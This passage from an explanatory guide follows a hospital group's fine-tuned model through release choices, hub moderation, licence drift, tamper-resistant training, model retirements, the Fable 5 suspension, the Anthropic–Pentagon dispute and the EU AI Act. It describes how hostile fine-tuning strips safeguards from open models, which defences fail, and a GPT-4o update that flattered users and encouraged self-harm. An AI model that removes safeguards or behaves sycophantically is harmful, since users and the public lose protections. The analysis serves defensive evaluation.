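Suppose the hospital group's fine-tuned model works well, and three neighbouring groups ask to use it. The hospital group could publish the weights for anyone to download, or it could host the model, keeping the weights on its own machines and letting the neighbours' software send messages there.

Publishing the model would be less work, but it could expose patients' messages. Language models memorise some of their training text, and this one was trained on 50,000 exchanges with patients. Someone who downloaded it might be able to extract a message, and the group could not take back the copy.

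### Publishing, listing and running a model

Hubs such as Hugging Face and Civitai do a third thing, which is to list models that other people upload. The safeguards that remain depend on which of the three an organisation does:

| Safeguard | Publishing a derivative model | Listing other people's models | Running a model for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated or staged access | Works until somebody passes the file on | The hub can offer gates to uploaders | The host can admit customers one at a time |
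| Use rules | A licence, which is hard to enforce | A content policy for uploaders | A contract, which the host can enforce by cutting off access |
| Monitoring | Only what users choose to report | Uploads, download counts and complaints | Requests and answers, as far as privacy terms allow |
| Suspension | None | The uploader's account | The customer's account |
| Takedown | Stops new downloads from that page | Stops new downloads from that hub | Stops all use of the host's copy |

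A gate requires people to give their details and accept terms before they download the model. This discourages casual misuse and gives the publisher a list of people to warn if something goes wrong.

Rules on how a model may be used are weaker than they appear. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it. A licence as broad as Apache 2.0 may also undermine such rules. Chae and colleagues point out that it doesn't require users to accept anything, and that its list of conditions for redistribution is exhaustive. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users were never clearly shown.

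If the hospital group runs the model for its neighbours, it can keep its filters in place and switch the model off for everyone within minutes. But its IT staff will be on call for four hospital groups.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights are stored in files, so anyone who has copied them can run the model without contacting the publisher. The publisher can't turn off the copies and usually doesn't know where they are.

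Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month. At that rate, a serious fault found a week after release would already be in about 700,000 downloads.

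Staged release reduces the danger by postponing the irreversible step. The developer gives the model to a few testers, then to a larger group, and publishes the weights only if nothing serious turns up. Casper and colleagues also examine three technical halfway stages:

- In split deployment, the user runs some of the network's layers and the developer keeps the rest. The two sides have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers.
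- Hardware locking ties the model to particular secure chips, which many smaller organisations could not afford.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. It is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and the hospital's has 10 billion.

The hospital doesn't need any of these. It could run the model for one neighbour for three months, then for all three, and only then consider publishing it.

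### How hubs moderate models

A hub can delete its own copy of a model, but users may upload it elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Civitai gave uploaders some notice, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

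Hugging Face relies heavily on its uploaders. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records that they must reduce the risks before uploading anything that could generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and uploaders can appeal. According to *Hugging Face*, by the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, the company also works with the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and shows users the results before they download. Such a scan can catch a file that would attack the hospital's computers, but not a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

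Hugging Face explains in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it weighs the tensions in each case in context. That is a sensible way to judge hard cases, but it is hard to apply across a hub that held over two million public models by 2025.

The results are patchy. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that somebody had removed their safeguards. By November the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. A tag alone is a poor reason for removal, though, because defenders sometimes need a model that refuses less, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack on its own systems.

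The case against Hugging Face is stronger for Spaces, a feature that lets people use uploaded models in a web browser without downloading anything. In a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan cites an audit by the watchdog AI Forensics. The audit found that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a woman in a photograph when given a six-word prompt. Of nearly 500 Spaces, 3 per cent showed signs of checking their outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded images.

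AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content. Of the requests these Spaces received, 73 per cent were sexual. More than 80 per cent of the sexual requests, or at least 58 per cent of all requests, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7 per cent of the sexual requests involved a minor.

Hugging Face has reportedly acknowledged that some developers of these tools have gaps in their safeguards, but said it had no technical means of filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform. That claim is true of weights that people run at home, but less convincing for Spaces, where a few operators already check outputs and Hugging Face controls the site. Hassan asked the company to explain the technical limits by 20 August 2026. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European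 Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

### What gets lost between parent and derivative

Information about a model disappears as people modify it and pass it on, even when nobody means any harm. The broadest evidence comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in about 48,000 (15 per cent) of 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative, usually to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the terms, but derivatives that changed it most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions.

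A parent's model card was also about twice as long as its derivative's on average, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Derivatives listed fewer languages, with a strong drift towards English, so a derivative may not support Polish, for example, even if its parent does.

Safety information is rarer still. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small base models in January 2026. They narrowed these to 1,298 with a keyword search, then used a language model to judge whether each card documented the task, the training method, the dataset and anything about safety. It found the task in 1,067 cards and the dataset in 362, but safety in only 147, or 5 per cent of the original collection. The share was 10 per cent for derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B. The keyword search may have missed some useful cards, but a card could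 also count as documenting safety if it announced that the adapter had removed the model's refusals.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada followed licences from datasets to models and then to the applications that use them. They examined 1.6 million models and traced the popular ones into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application, a permissive licence replaced restrictive terms.

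*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study, traced 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. In 62 per cent, at least one component had no declared licence. Among the chains with a licence at every stage, permissive labels were kept from dataset to application 95 per cent of the time, while labels with stricter obligations were kept at most 7 per cent of the time in any category. AI-specific licences were kept in only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a programming model, 314 had dropped its AI-specific label. Such licences can prohibit uses like medical decision-making, so a hospital that relied on the application's label could unknowingly break a restriction set earlier in the chain.

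These figures probably overstate how many developers broke a licence, because the researchers compared labels, and an application's label may cover only its own code while the model's terms still apply to the model. The researchers could trace only models that declared their training data, 7.1 per cent of those on Hugging Face.

Even a correct licence label may not be enough, because permissive licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and copyright notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Among applications that used models with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent kept the notice.

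### A procedure for releasing a derivative

Most of these losses are cheap to prevent. Before the hospital group gives its model to anyone, it should do the following:

1. Record the lineage. The card should name the exact parent (which Cursor's launch post left out) and its version, the parent's own ancestors where known, the training data, and any text that other models wrote. Hugging Face's cards already have fields for the base model and the datasets.
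2. Test the derivative itself, because its parent's results no longer apply. This includes any compressed copy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that safety scores also shift with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The group should therefore repeat the tests and publish the settings and the number of runs.
3. Pass on the licence as a file, with the copyright notices, and repeat any restrictions on use in the card. If the parent's terms conflict with a dataset's, a lawyer should look at them before release.
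4. State which safeguards have changed and which nobody has retested. The entry might read: "Refusals about overdoses: changed and retested. Refusals about weapons: not retested. Message filters, dose checks and nurse review: not included." The last line matters most, because a neighbour who has seen the complete assistant working might assume that its protections are in the weights.
5. Name a contact for incidents. Somebody has to read the messages and have the authority to suspend the release.
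6. Decide in advance when to withdraw the model. Reasonable triggers would be a patient's message that someone has extracted from the weights, or a dangerous dosing error that the group can't fix within a week.

When the group withdraws a model, it should stop the downloads and write to everyone who registered for access. It should also leave up a page explaining the withdrawal, so that people still running the model can find out why it was withdrawn.

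### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to build protections into weights that later training can't easily remove. One common approach is to rehearse the attack. During training, software takes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and measures how much harmful ability it gains. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would gain less. In simplified form, the software looks for weights θ that minimise

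error on ordinary tasks(θ) + λ × harmful ability(attack(θ))

Here attack(θ) is the model after the rehearsed fine-tuning, and λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for protection.

Casper and colleagues observe that each of these methods trains against a narrow class of attacks, and that a defence can hold against one kind and fail against another. A real attacker can choose a different kind, and might change the learning rate, delete some of the weights or merge the model with another one. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred training steps. The units differ, since one step usually covers several examples, but the gap is still large. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge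 and fluency.

Filtering the pre-training data has resisted harmful fine-tuning for longer. But Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of such fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable harmful training data could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, though nobody knows how much bigger.

Another proposal is to teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures. So far such edits don't hold reliably when the question changes, and they can disturb related beliefs. In a medical model, a false belief about a toxin could lead to dangerous advice for someone who had swallowed it.

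Other methods only help people trace a model. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights, but current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning, compression or merging. Investigators can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole hub would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods can't handle merged models.

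Developers report using few of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for 16 prominent open models, ten widely downloaded language models and six image or video models. The documentation for eight models mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how its model behaved after hostile fine-tuning. None of the documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing methods. Some developers may have used these methods without reporting them.

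An organisation that doesn't control the original training has even fewer safeguards available. It can't filter the pre-training data, because pre-training is already finished. It could in principle run tamper-resistant training on downloaded weights, but it would need research staff to repeat the work after every fine-tuning and check that the model's answers had not got worse. The protection would also achieve little, because anyone who wanted to misuse the model could download the unprotected original instead.

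The hospital group can at least afford a tampering test, because the chip time would cost less than its original fine-tuning. It could fine-tune copies of the parent and the derivative on a few hundred harmful examples and compare how quickly each begins to comply with harmful requests. If the derivative complied much sooner than its parent, the group should report that in the model card.

### The dispute over releasing weights

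Every organisation that builds on open models has a stake in the much larger question of whether developers should publish the weights of capable models at all.

Supporters of openness have good evidence that outsiders find faults developers miss or don't report. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's weights itself, and most of the experiments on hidden triggers, inherited traits and weakened refusals depended on weights that researchers could inspect and retrain. Openness also lets people adapt models for users the original developer served poorly, as the IndicGuard team did for speakers of Indic languages.

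Local control matters most where there is little computing power. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs. Elsewhere, an organisation can send its data abroad or run a small downloaded model on its own servers. Comprehensive evidence about the economic value of open weights is limited, according to Özcan and colleagues, although they report nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier.

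The best evidence on the other side concerns harm that has already happened. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. No developer can monitor that use or stop it. Smaller models can be dangerous too, since many image generators are far smaller than leading language models.

For catastrophic harm, such as help with making a biological weapon, the argument relies on forecasts. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights. They reply that if developers wait for proof, the model that provides it will already have been released. This is a serious argument because release is permanent, but it doesn't show which models are dangerous enough to withhold.

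Gomes objects that restrictions may push people towards unsupervised channels. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they do not involve open weights or show that the restrictions did more harm than good.

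He argues more convincingly that customers can also remove the safeguards from closed models through hosted fine-tuning. But a developer can shut down a fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing, while it can't withdraw model weights that others have already downloaded.

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers decide how openly to release each model based on the evidence about its risks. This seems better than a general rule, provided the evidence includes tests after hostile fine-tuning. But it binds only the developers who accept it and, as Özcan and colleagues admit, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

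Whether to release an open model depends largely on how much harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older open ones. Casper and colleagues consider this unclear. A derivative of a model that is already public usually adds little danger of misuse unless the new training taught it something harmful. The hospital group keeps its weights private because the training data contains patients' messages. If it wants to publish a version, it should go back to the original parent model and train on exchanges that its nurses have invented.

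## Dealing with the original developer after adoption

The hospital group will depend on the original developer long after the assistant goes into service. If the group rents the model, the developer can change it, retire it or cut off access. If the group runs downloaded weights, the developer can't do any of these things, but it also won't fix the group's copy.

### Fixed versions and moving names

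Every request to a paid interface includes a model name. A name with a date in it, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, refers to one fixed version, but a name like gpt-5.1-chat-latest refers to whichever version the developer has currently assigned to it. The model can therefore change even if nobody at the hospital has touched the software.

Names with neither a date nor the word "latest" are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page treats claude-opus-4-5 as a shorter name for one dated model. But OpenAI lists the voice model gpt-realtime-mini with a version from December 2025, although there was also an October version. On OpenAI's community forum, a customer compared the undated name with the October version and reported worse results in languages other than English. One complaint is weak evidence, but a hospital whose patients write in Polish would want to find such a change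 in testing rather than in use.

The hospital should therefore use dated model names and record the name with every answer. The developer can still change the interface around a fixed model. Since October 2026, for example, the newest version of Anthropic's interface has rejected any request that sets the temperature. A hospital that kept the temperature low to get steadier answers would have to remove the setting and repeat its tests.

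Developers also close services that support their models. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its tools for storing instructions and running tests. The hospital should keep its instructions and test messages in its own files.

### How much notice customers get

The minimum notice varies a great deal between providers, as their terms in late 2026 show:

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Conditions |
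|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | Same exception |
| OpenAI, preview models | As little as 2 weeks | OpenAI advises against relying on them |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | Newer models also have an earliest retirement date, a year after release |
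| DigitalOcean, a host | 14 days | May follow the developer's own dates for models such as Claude |

OpenAI doesn't always give six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its list of retirements doesn't mention a safety or compliance reason.

Anthropic meets its minimum notice period but now rarely exceeds it. In the first half of 2025, it gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months' notice. All five of its 2026 announcements gave 60 to 62 days.

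On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, and recommended Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Sixty days' notice is far too short for a hospital that needs nine months to approve a clinical tool. Even if the hospital had started approving Opus 5.5 when it came out in September, it would not finish until June, five months after Opus 4.5 retired. The hospital therefore has to start work on a successor at least nine months before the current model retires, without waiting for a notice.

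Retirement dates also depend on who sells the model. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google Cloud's two versions of Claude have their own retirement schedules. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft planned to retire its standard deployments of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's date, and to start upgrading them automatically on 9 March. A customer that missed the announcement could have had a different model answering patients three weeks before the retirement date.

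If the hospital buys its assistant from a software company, it may not hear from the developer at all, since Anthropic emails only customers who use a model through Anthropic's own interface. Make, which sells automation software, passed on such news in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, warning its customers that their workflows would fail after that date. Notices can also contain mistakes. In two threads on OpenAI's forum, users report retirement emails that did not match the official list. The safest course is to have the hospital's software check the shutdown date each day, which OpenAI's interface now allows.

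### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order may cut off access to a model without the notice customers get before a retirement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a related model with stronger hacking abilities, requiring Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against misuse for hacking, and access returned on 1 July.

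The evidence of harm to customers is mostly anecdotal. CXM (2026) quotes Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that British hospitals had been piloting the model and had to stop. Carns named no hospitals and was making a political point about Britain's dependence on foreign technology. The damage was probably limited because few organisations can build a working service in three days, and the order covered only the two newest models, so customers could go back to an older one such as Opus 4.8. If the government had issued the same order a year after release, many more services would have stopped.

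Customers got back a slightly different product. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reports that the restored Fable 5 handed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already planned such handovers for sensitive topics at launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*. Because a model other than the one requested may answer, a hospital should repeat its tests after any interruption, even if the model's name is unchanged.

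The law firm Greenberg Traurig drew a different lesson for customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their AI users' nationality. This would be close to unworkable for a hospital, which would have to ask patients for their passports before answering medical questions.

People outside the government and the developers can't easily judge how likely another such order is. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models, which the administration reportedly finished in early August and declined to publish. Conner (2026) points out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for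 American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, a hospital that uses one of the newest models depends on the government's consent as well as the developer's. An assistant that answers questions about scans doesn't need such a model, so the hospital can reduce the risk by choosing a less advanced one.

### Downloaded weights

Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so an order like the one of 12 June could not have switched off a copy the hospital had already downloaded. But the developer can't correct mistakes in that copy either. If it discovers that the model gives bad advice about a blood thinner, it can correct a rented model for every customer in an afternoon. For the hospital, it can at best publish a new version, and the hospital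 then has to learn of it, repeat its fine-tuning, and test the result. The hospital should assign someone on the IT staff to read the developer's announcements each month and to install security updates for the software that runs the model.

Downloading the model doesn't help if the hospital then relies on a host's copy. DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice before it retires a model, removing it from the control panel after the first week and shutting it down after the second. A hospital that rents its machines should keep its own copy of the weights elsewhere and check that it can start the model there.

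### Testing a new version

Whichever route it uses, the hospital will sooner or later have to replace the model. It could do so as follows:

1. Keep a fixed test set of past messages, with the names removed, and the clinicians' grades for the current version's answers. Keep the dangerous cases in a separate set.
2. Run the new version on the same messages. If the instructions need rewriting, use other messages for that work, or staff will end up fitting the wording to the test.
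3. Compare the results with a threshold that the hospital wrote down before it saw them.
4. Run both versions in parallel for a month, showing patients only the old version's answers. At the earlier price this costs about $25 a day. Staff can count how often each version refuses and read a sample of the messages on which the two disagree.
5. Switch gradually, starting with perhaps 500 messages a day.
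6. Keep a fallback model ready. The old version will do until it retires. After that the hospital needs a tested model from another developer, preferably one it has downloaded, and should send it an hour's messages every month to make sure the switch still works.

The size of the test set depends on how small a decline the hospital wants to catch. Suppose clinicians count an answer as correct only if it is accurate, complete and gives the right telephone number, and that 95 per cent of the current version's answers pass. The hospital wants to notice if the new version manages only 92 per cent, which would mean 300 more flawed answers a day. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real fall of this size. If each version answers different messages, the number needed per version is

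n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.92, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements. This gives 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055 cases per version. At three minutes an answer, grading both sets takes about 106 hours.

As in the comparison of base models, sending the same messages to both versions reduces the number needed. Suppose the new version gets 4 per cent of messages wrong that the old one got right, and gets 1 per cent right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy still falls by three points overall, but about 435 messages are now enough to detect the fall. If the clinicians have already graded the old answers, grading the new ones takes them 22 hours.

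Smaller declines take many more cases to detect. The hospital would need about 8,150 cases per version to detect a fall from 95 to 94 per cent if it tested each version on different messages.

It is better to accept the new version only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change excludes a fall of three points or more. Finding no significant decline is not enough, because with 80 per cent power the test misses a real three-point fall one time in five. Under this rule, with 1,055 different messages per version, an equally good version would pass nearly nine times out of ten, and one that was three points worse about one time in forty.

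The hospital can fit the testing and the parallel month into Anthropic's 60 days, but not the nine months of approval. It could ask its approval committee to approve the procedure once, so that a version that passes needs only a short review.

### What an adopter can ask for

Anyone can report a fault, but this is the weakest form of influence because the developer doesn't have to reply. A good report gives the exact model version, an example message with the patient's details removed, and how often the fault recurs in, say, twenty attempts.

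Customers have occasionally changed a developer's mind by complaining in large numbers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back. OpenAI (2026) attributes the reversal to feedback from some paying subscribers, who said they needed more time to move their work to another model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months later, on 13 February 2026, but let business customers keep it inside their customised chatbots until 3 April. By then, Fortune (2026) reports, 0.1 per cent of users still chose it every day, perhaps 100,000 people. Some of them objected that the newer model's extra safeguards made it colder, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

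Complaints from organisations that build on the models have achieved less. Users of OpenAI's forum have asked it to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a real replacement for its behaviour, and to keep two older voice models because listeners know the voices. The shutdown dates for all three models still stood in mid-November. One customer on the forum asked OpenAI to publish shutdown dates through its interface, and it now does, though it may well have planned this anyway.

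Contract terms are stronger because the developer has to keep to them. The hospital could ask for:

- nine months' notice before a version retires;
- a warning before the developer changes its filters;
- the results of the developer's own safety tests on each new version;
- the right to have an independent evaluator search the weights for hidden triggers.

The first of these places a real burden on the developer. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones, so every extra month of availability takes up chips it would prefer to use elsewhere. OpenAI sometimes sells customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, which suggests that large customers can buy more time. But no contract would have protected anyone from the order of 12 June. The hospital should therefore insist on at least one term that helps after a sudden loss of access, such as the right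 to a prompt copy of all its records.

A custom version goes further, because the developer trains the model for one customer. OpenAI is phasing out hosted fine-tuning, the cheap form of this. In the strongest form, joint development, the customer helps make design decisions before training begins. The five models Apple developed with Google are the best-known example, but Apple had its own chips, data and researchers to contribute.

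### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 tested how much a very powerful customer can get from an unwilling developer. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

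Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk, which let the department exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. The department also ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

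The department based its case on its dependence on Anthropic. In a memorandum, an official cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. The official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the software might stop working. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't expect to keep a "private veto over lawful operations". In its view, elected officials and those who answer to them should decide how the country fights.

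Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote switch and that it had stated its restrictions openly. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 27 August, calling it "unlawful retaliation". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". The ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

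On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. On the missing switch, it said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

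Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the majority's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

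The majority's remark about new versions applies equally to hospitals and armies. A customer may hold a copy that nobody can switch off remotely, but it will want the next version, and the developer decides how that version behaves. But Henderson's reading of the law seems closer to ordinary commercial practice, since almost every developer publishes restrictions and the majority's definition could cover many of them.

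The dispute shows that the department could get exceptions where Anthropic was willing to compromise, but it did not get the two clauses removed. It could also end the contract and impose losses that Anthropic told the court might reach hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the department could not stop using Claude at once, and gave itself three times as long to remove it as Anthropic gives ordinary customers before retiring a model. The department did have other suppliers, since Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, also describes military contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

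The same government got much faster results as a regulator when its export controls on Fable 5 led Anthropic to add safeguards within three weeks. Anthropic probably found it easier to add a safeguard than to drop a principle, but the order also stopped sales to every customer, while the defence contract affected only one.

### Taking part in model design

A hospital acting alone has little hope of getting a developer to change a model, since even the Pentagon can't negotiate two clauses out of a contract. The hospital would spend about $9,000 a year on a paid interface, an amount Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure roughly every seven seconds, by Epoch AI's estimate. The developer also trains one model for everybody, so any change it makes for the hospital reaches other customers. For example, a hospital wants the model to answer a question about a toddler and paracetamol, while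 the maker of a homework app might want it to refuse any question about doses.

Some researchers have proposed letting users and affected communities take a direct part in design. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. This method can settle broad principles, such as whether a chatbot should stay neutral in politics. But it is a poor way to decide what an assistant should tell a patient who has missed a dose of a blood thinner, because few participants would know enough about the subject or have a stake in it.

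In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh and colleagues (2024) see a problem with any attempt to involve communities in designing a model meant for every purpose, because people can discuss harms usefully when they know the setting, and a foundation model has no particular setting. They propose dividing the work into three layers. The foundation layer is the general model. In the "subfloor" above it, people from one field develop shared tools, standards and governance. The "surface" layer is the particular application, which the people it affects help to shape. Clinical care is one of their three case studies.

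For the hospital, a subfloor might be an association of hospital groups and patients' organisations that maintains one set of test messages, agrees which requests an assistant should refuse, and perhaps fine-tunes an open model for all its members. If twenty groups split the 150 hours of grading that a 3,000-answer test requires equally, each would spend 7.5 hours on every new version.

The proposal has weaknesses. Somebody has to pay for the association and run it for years, and the largest hospitals could easily dominate it. Patients who don't belong to any organisation might have no say. The association also couldn't change the pre-training data, and its fine-tuning could weaken the model's refusals, as anyone's can. Still, it would let people who understand medical answers make the decisions about them, which a vote on general principles doesn't do.

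An association of hospital groups could also bargain with the developer. A thousand groups paying $9,000 a year each would bring in $9 million a year, far less than the Pentagon's contract was worth, so they should not expect a say in training. They could reasonably ask for less, for example nine months' notice before the developer retires a single version they all use. The developer would have to keep only one old model running, and the hospitals could threaten to move together to a downloadable model they had already tested.

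## What the law asks of each party

The EU's AI Act entitles a hospital group in the European Union to some information from a developer, so the group doesn't have to bargain for everything it wants. The Act also gives the group duties of its own. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed several of these rules and postponed the strictest.

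The Act treats models and systems separately. It calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model", while a system is the finished product, such as the patients' assistant. The "provider" of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. If the hospital builds its assistant on a rented or downloaded model, the model's developer is the provider of the model, and the hospital is both provider and deployer of the system. If the hospital buys a finished assistant from a software company, it is only a deployer. Developers outside the EU have the same duties if they supply their models in the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

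| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers; chatbots must tell users that they are AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models released before August 2025 |
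| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

### What developers owe those who build on their models

Under Article 53, model providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained the model on. The European Commission explains that they must also give documentation to anyone who builds a system on the model, without waiting for a request. This documentation must cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and parameters, how to integrate it, and the type, origin and curation of its training data.

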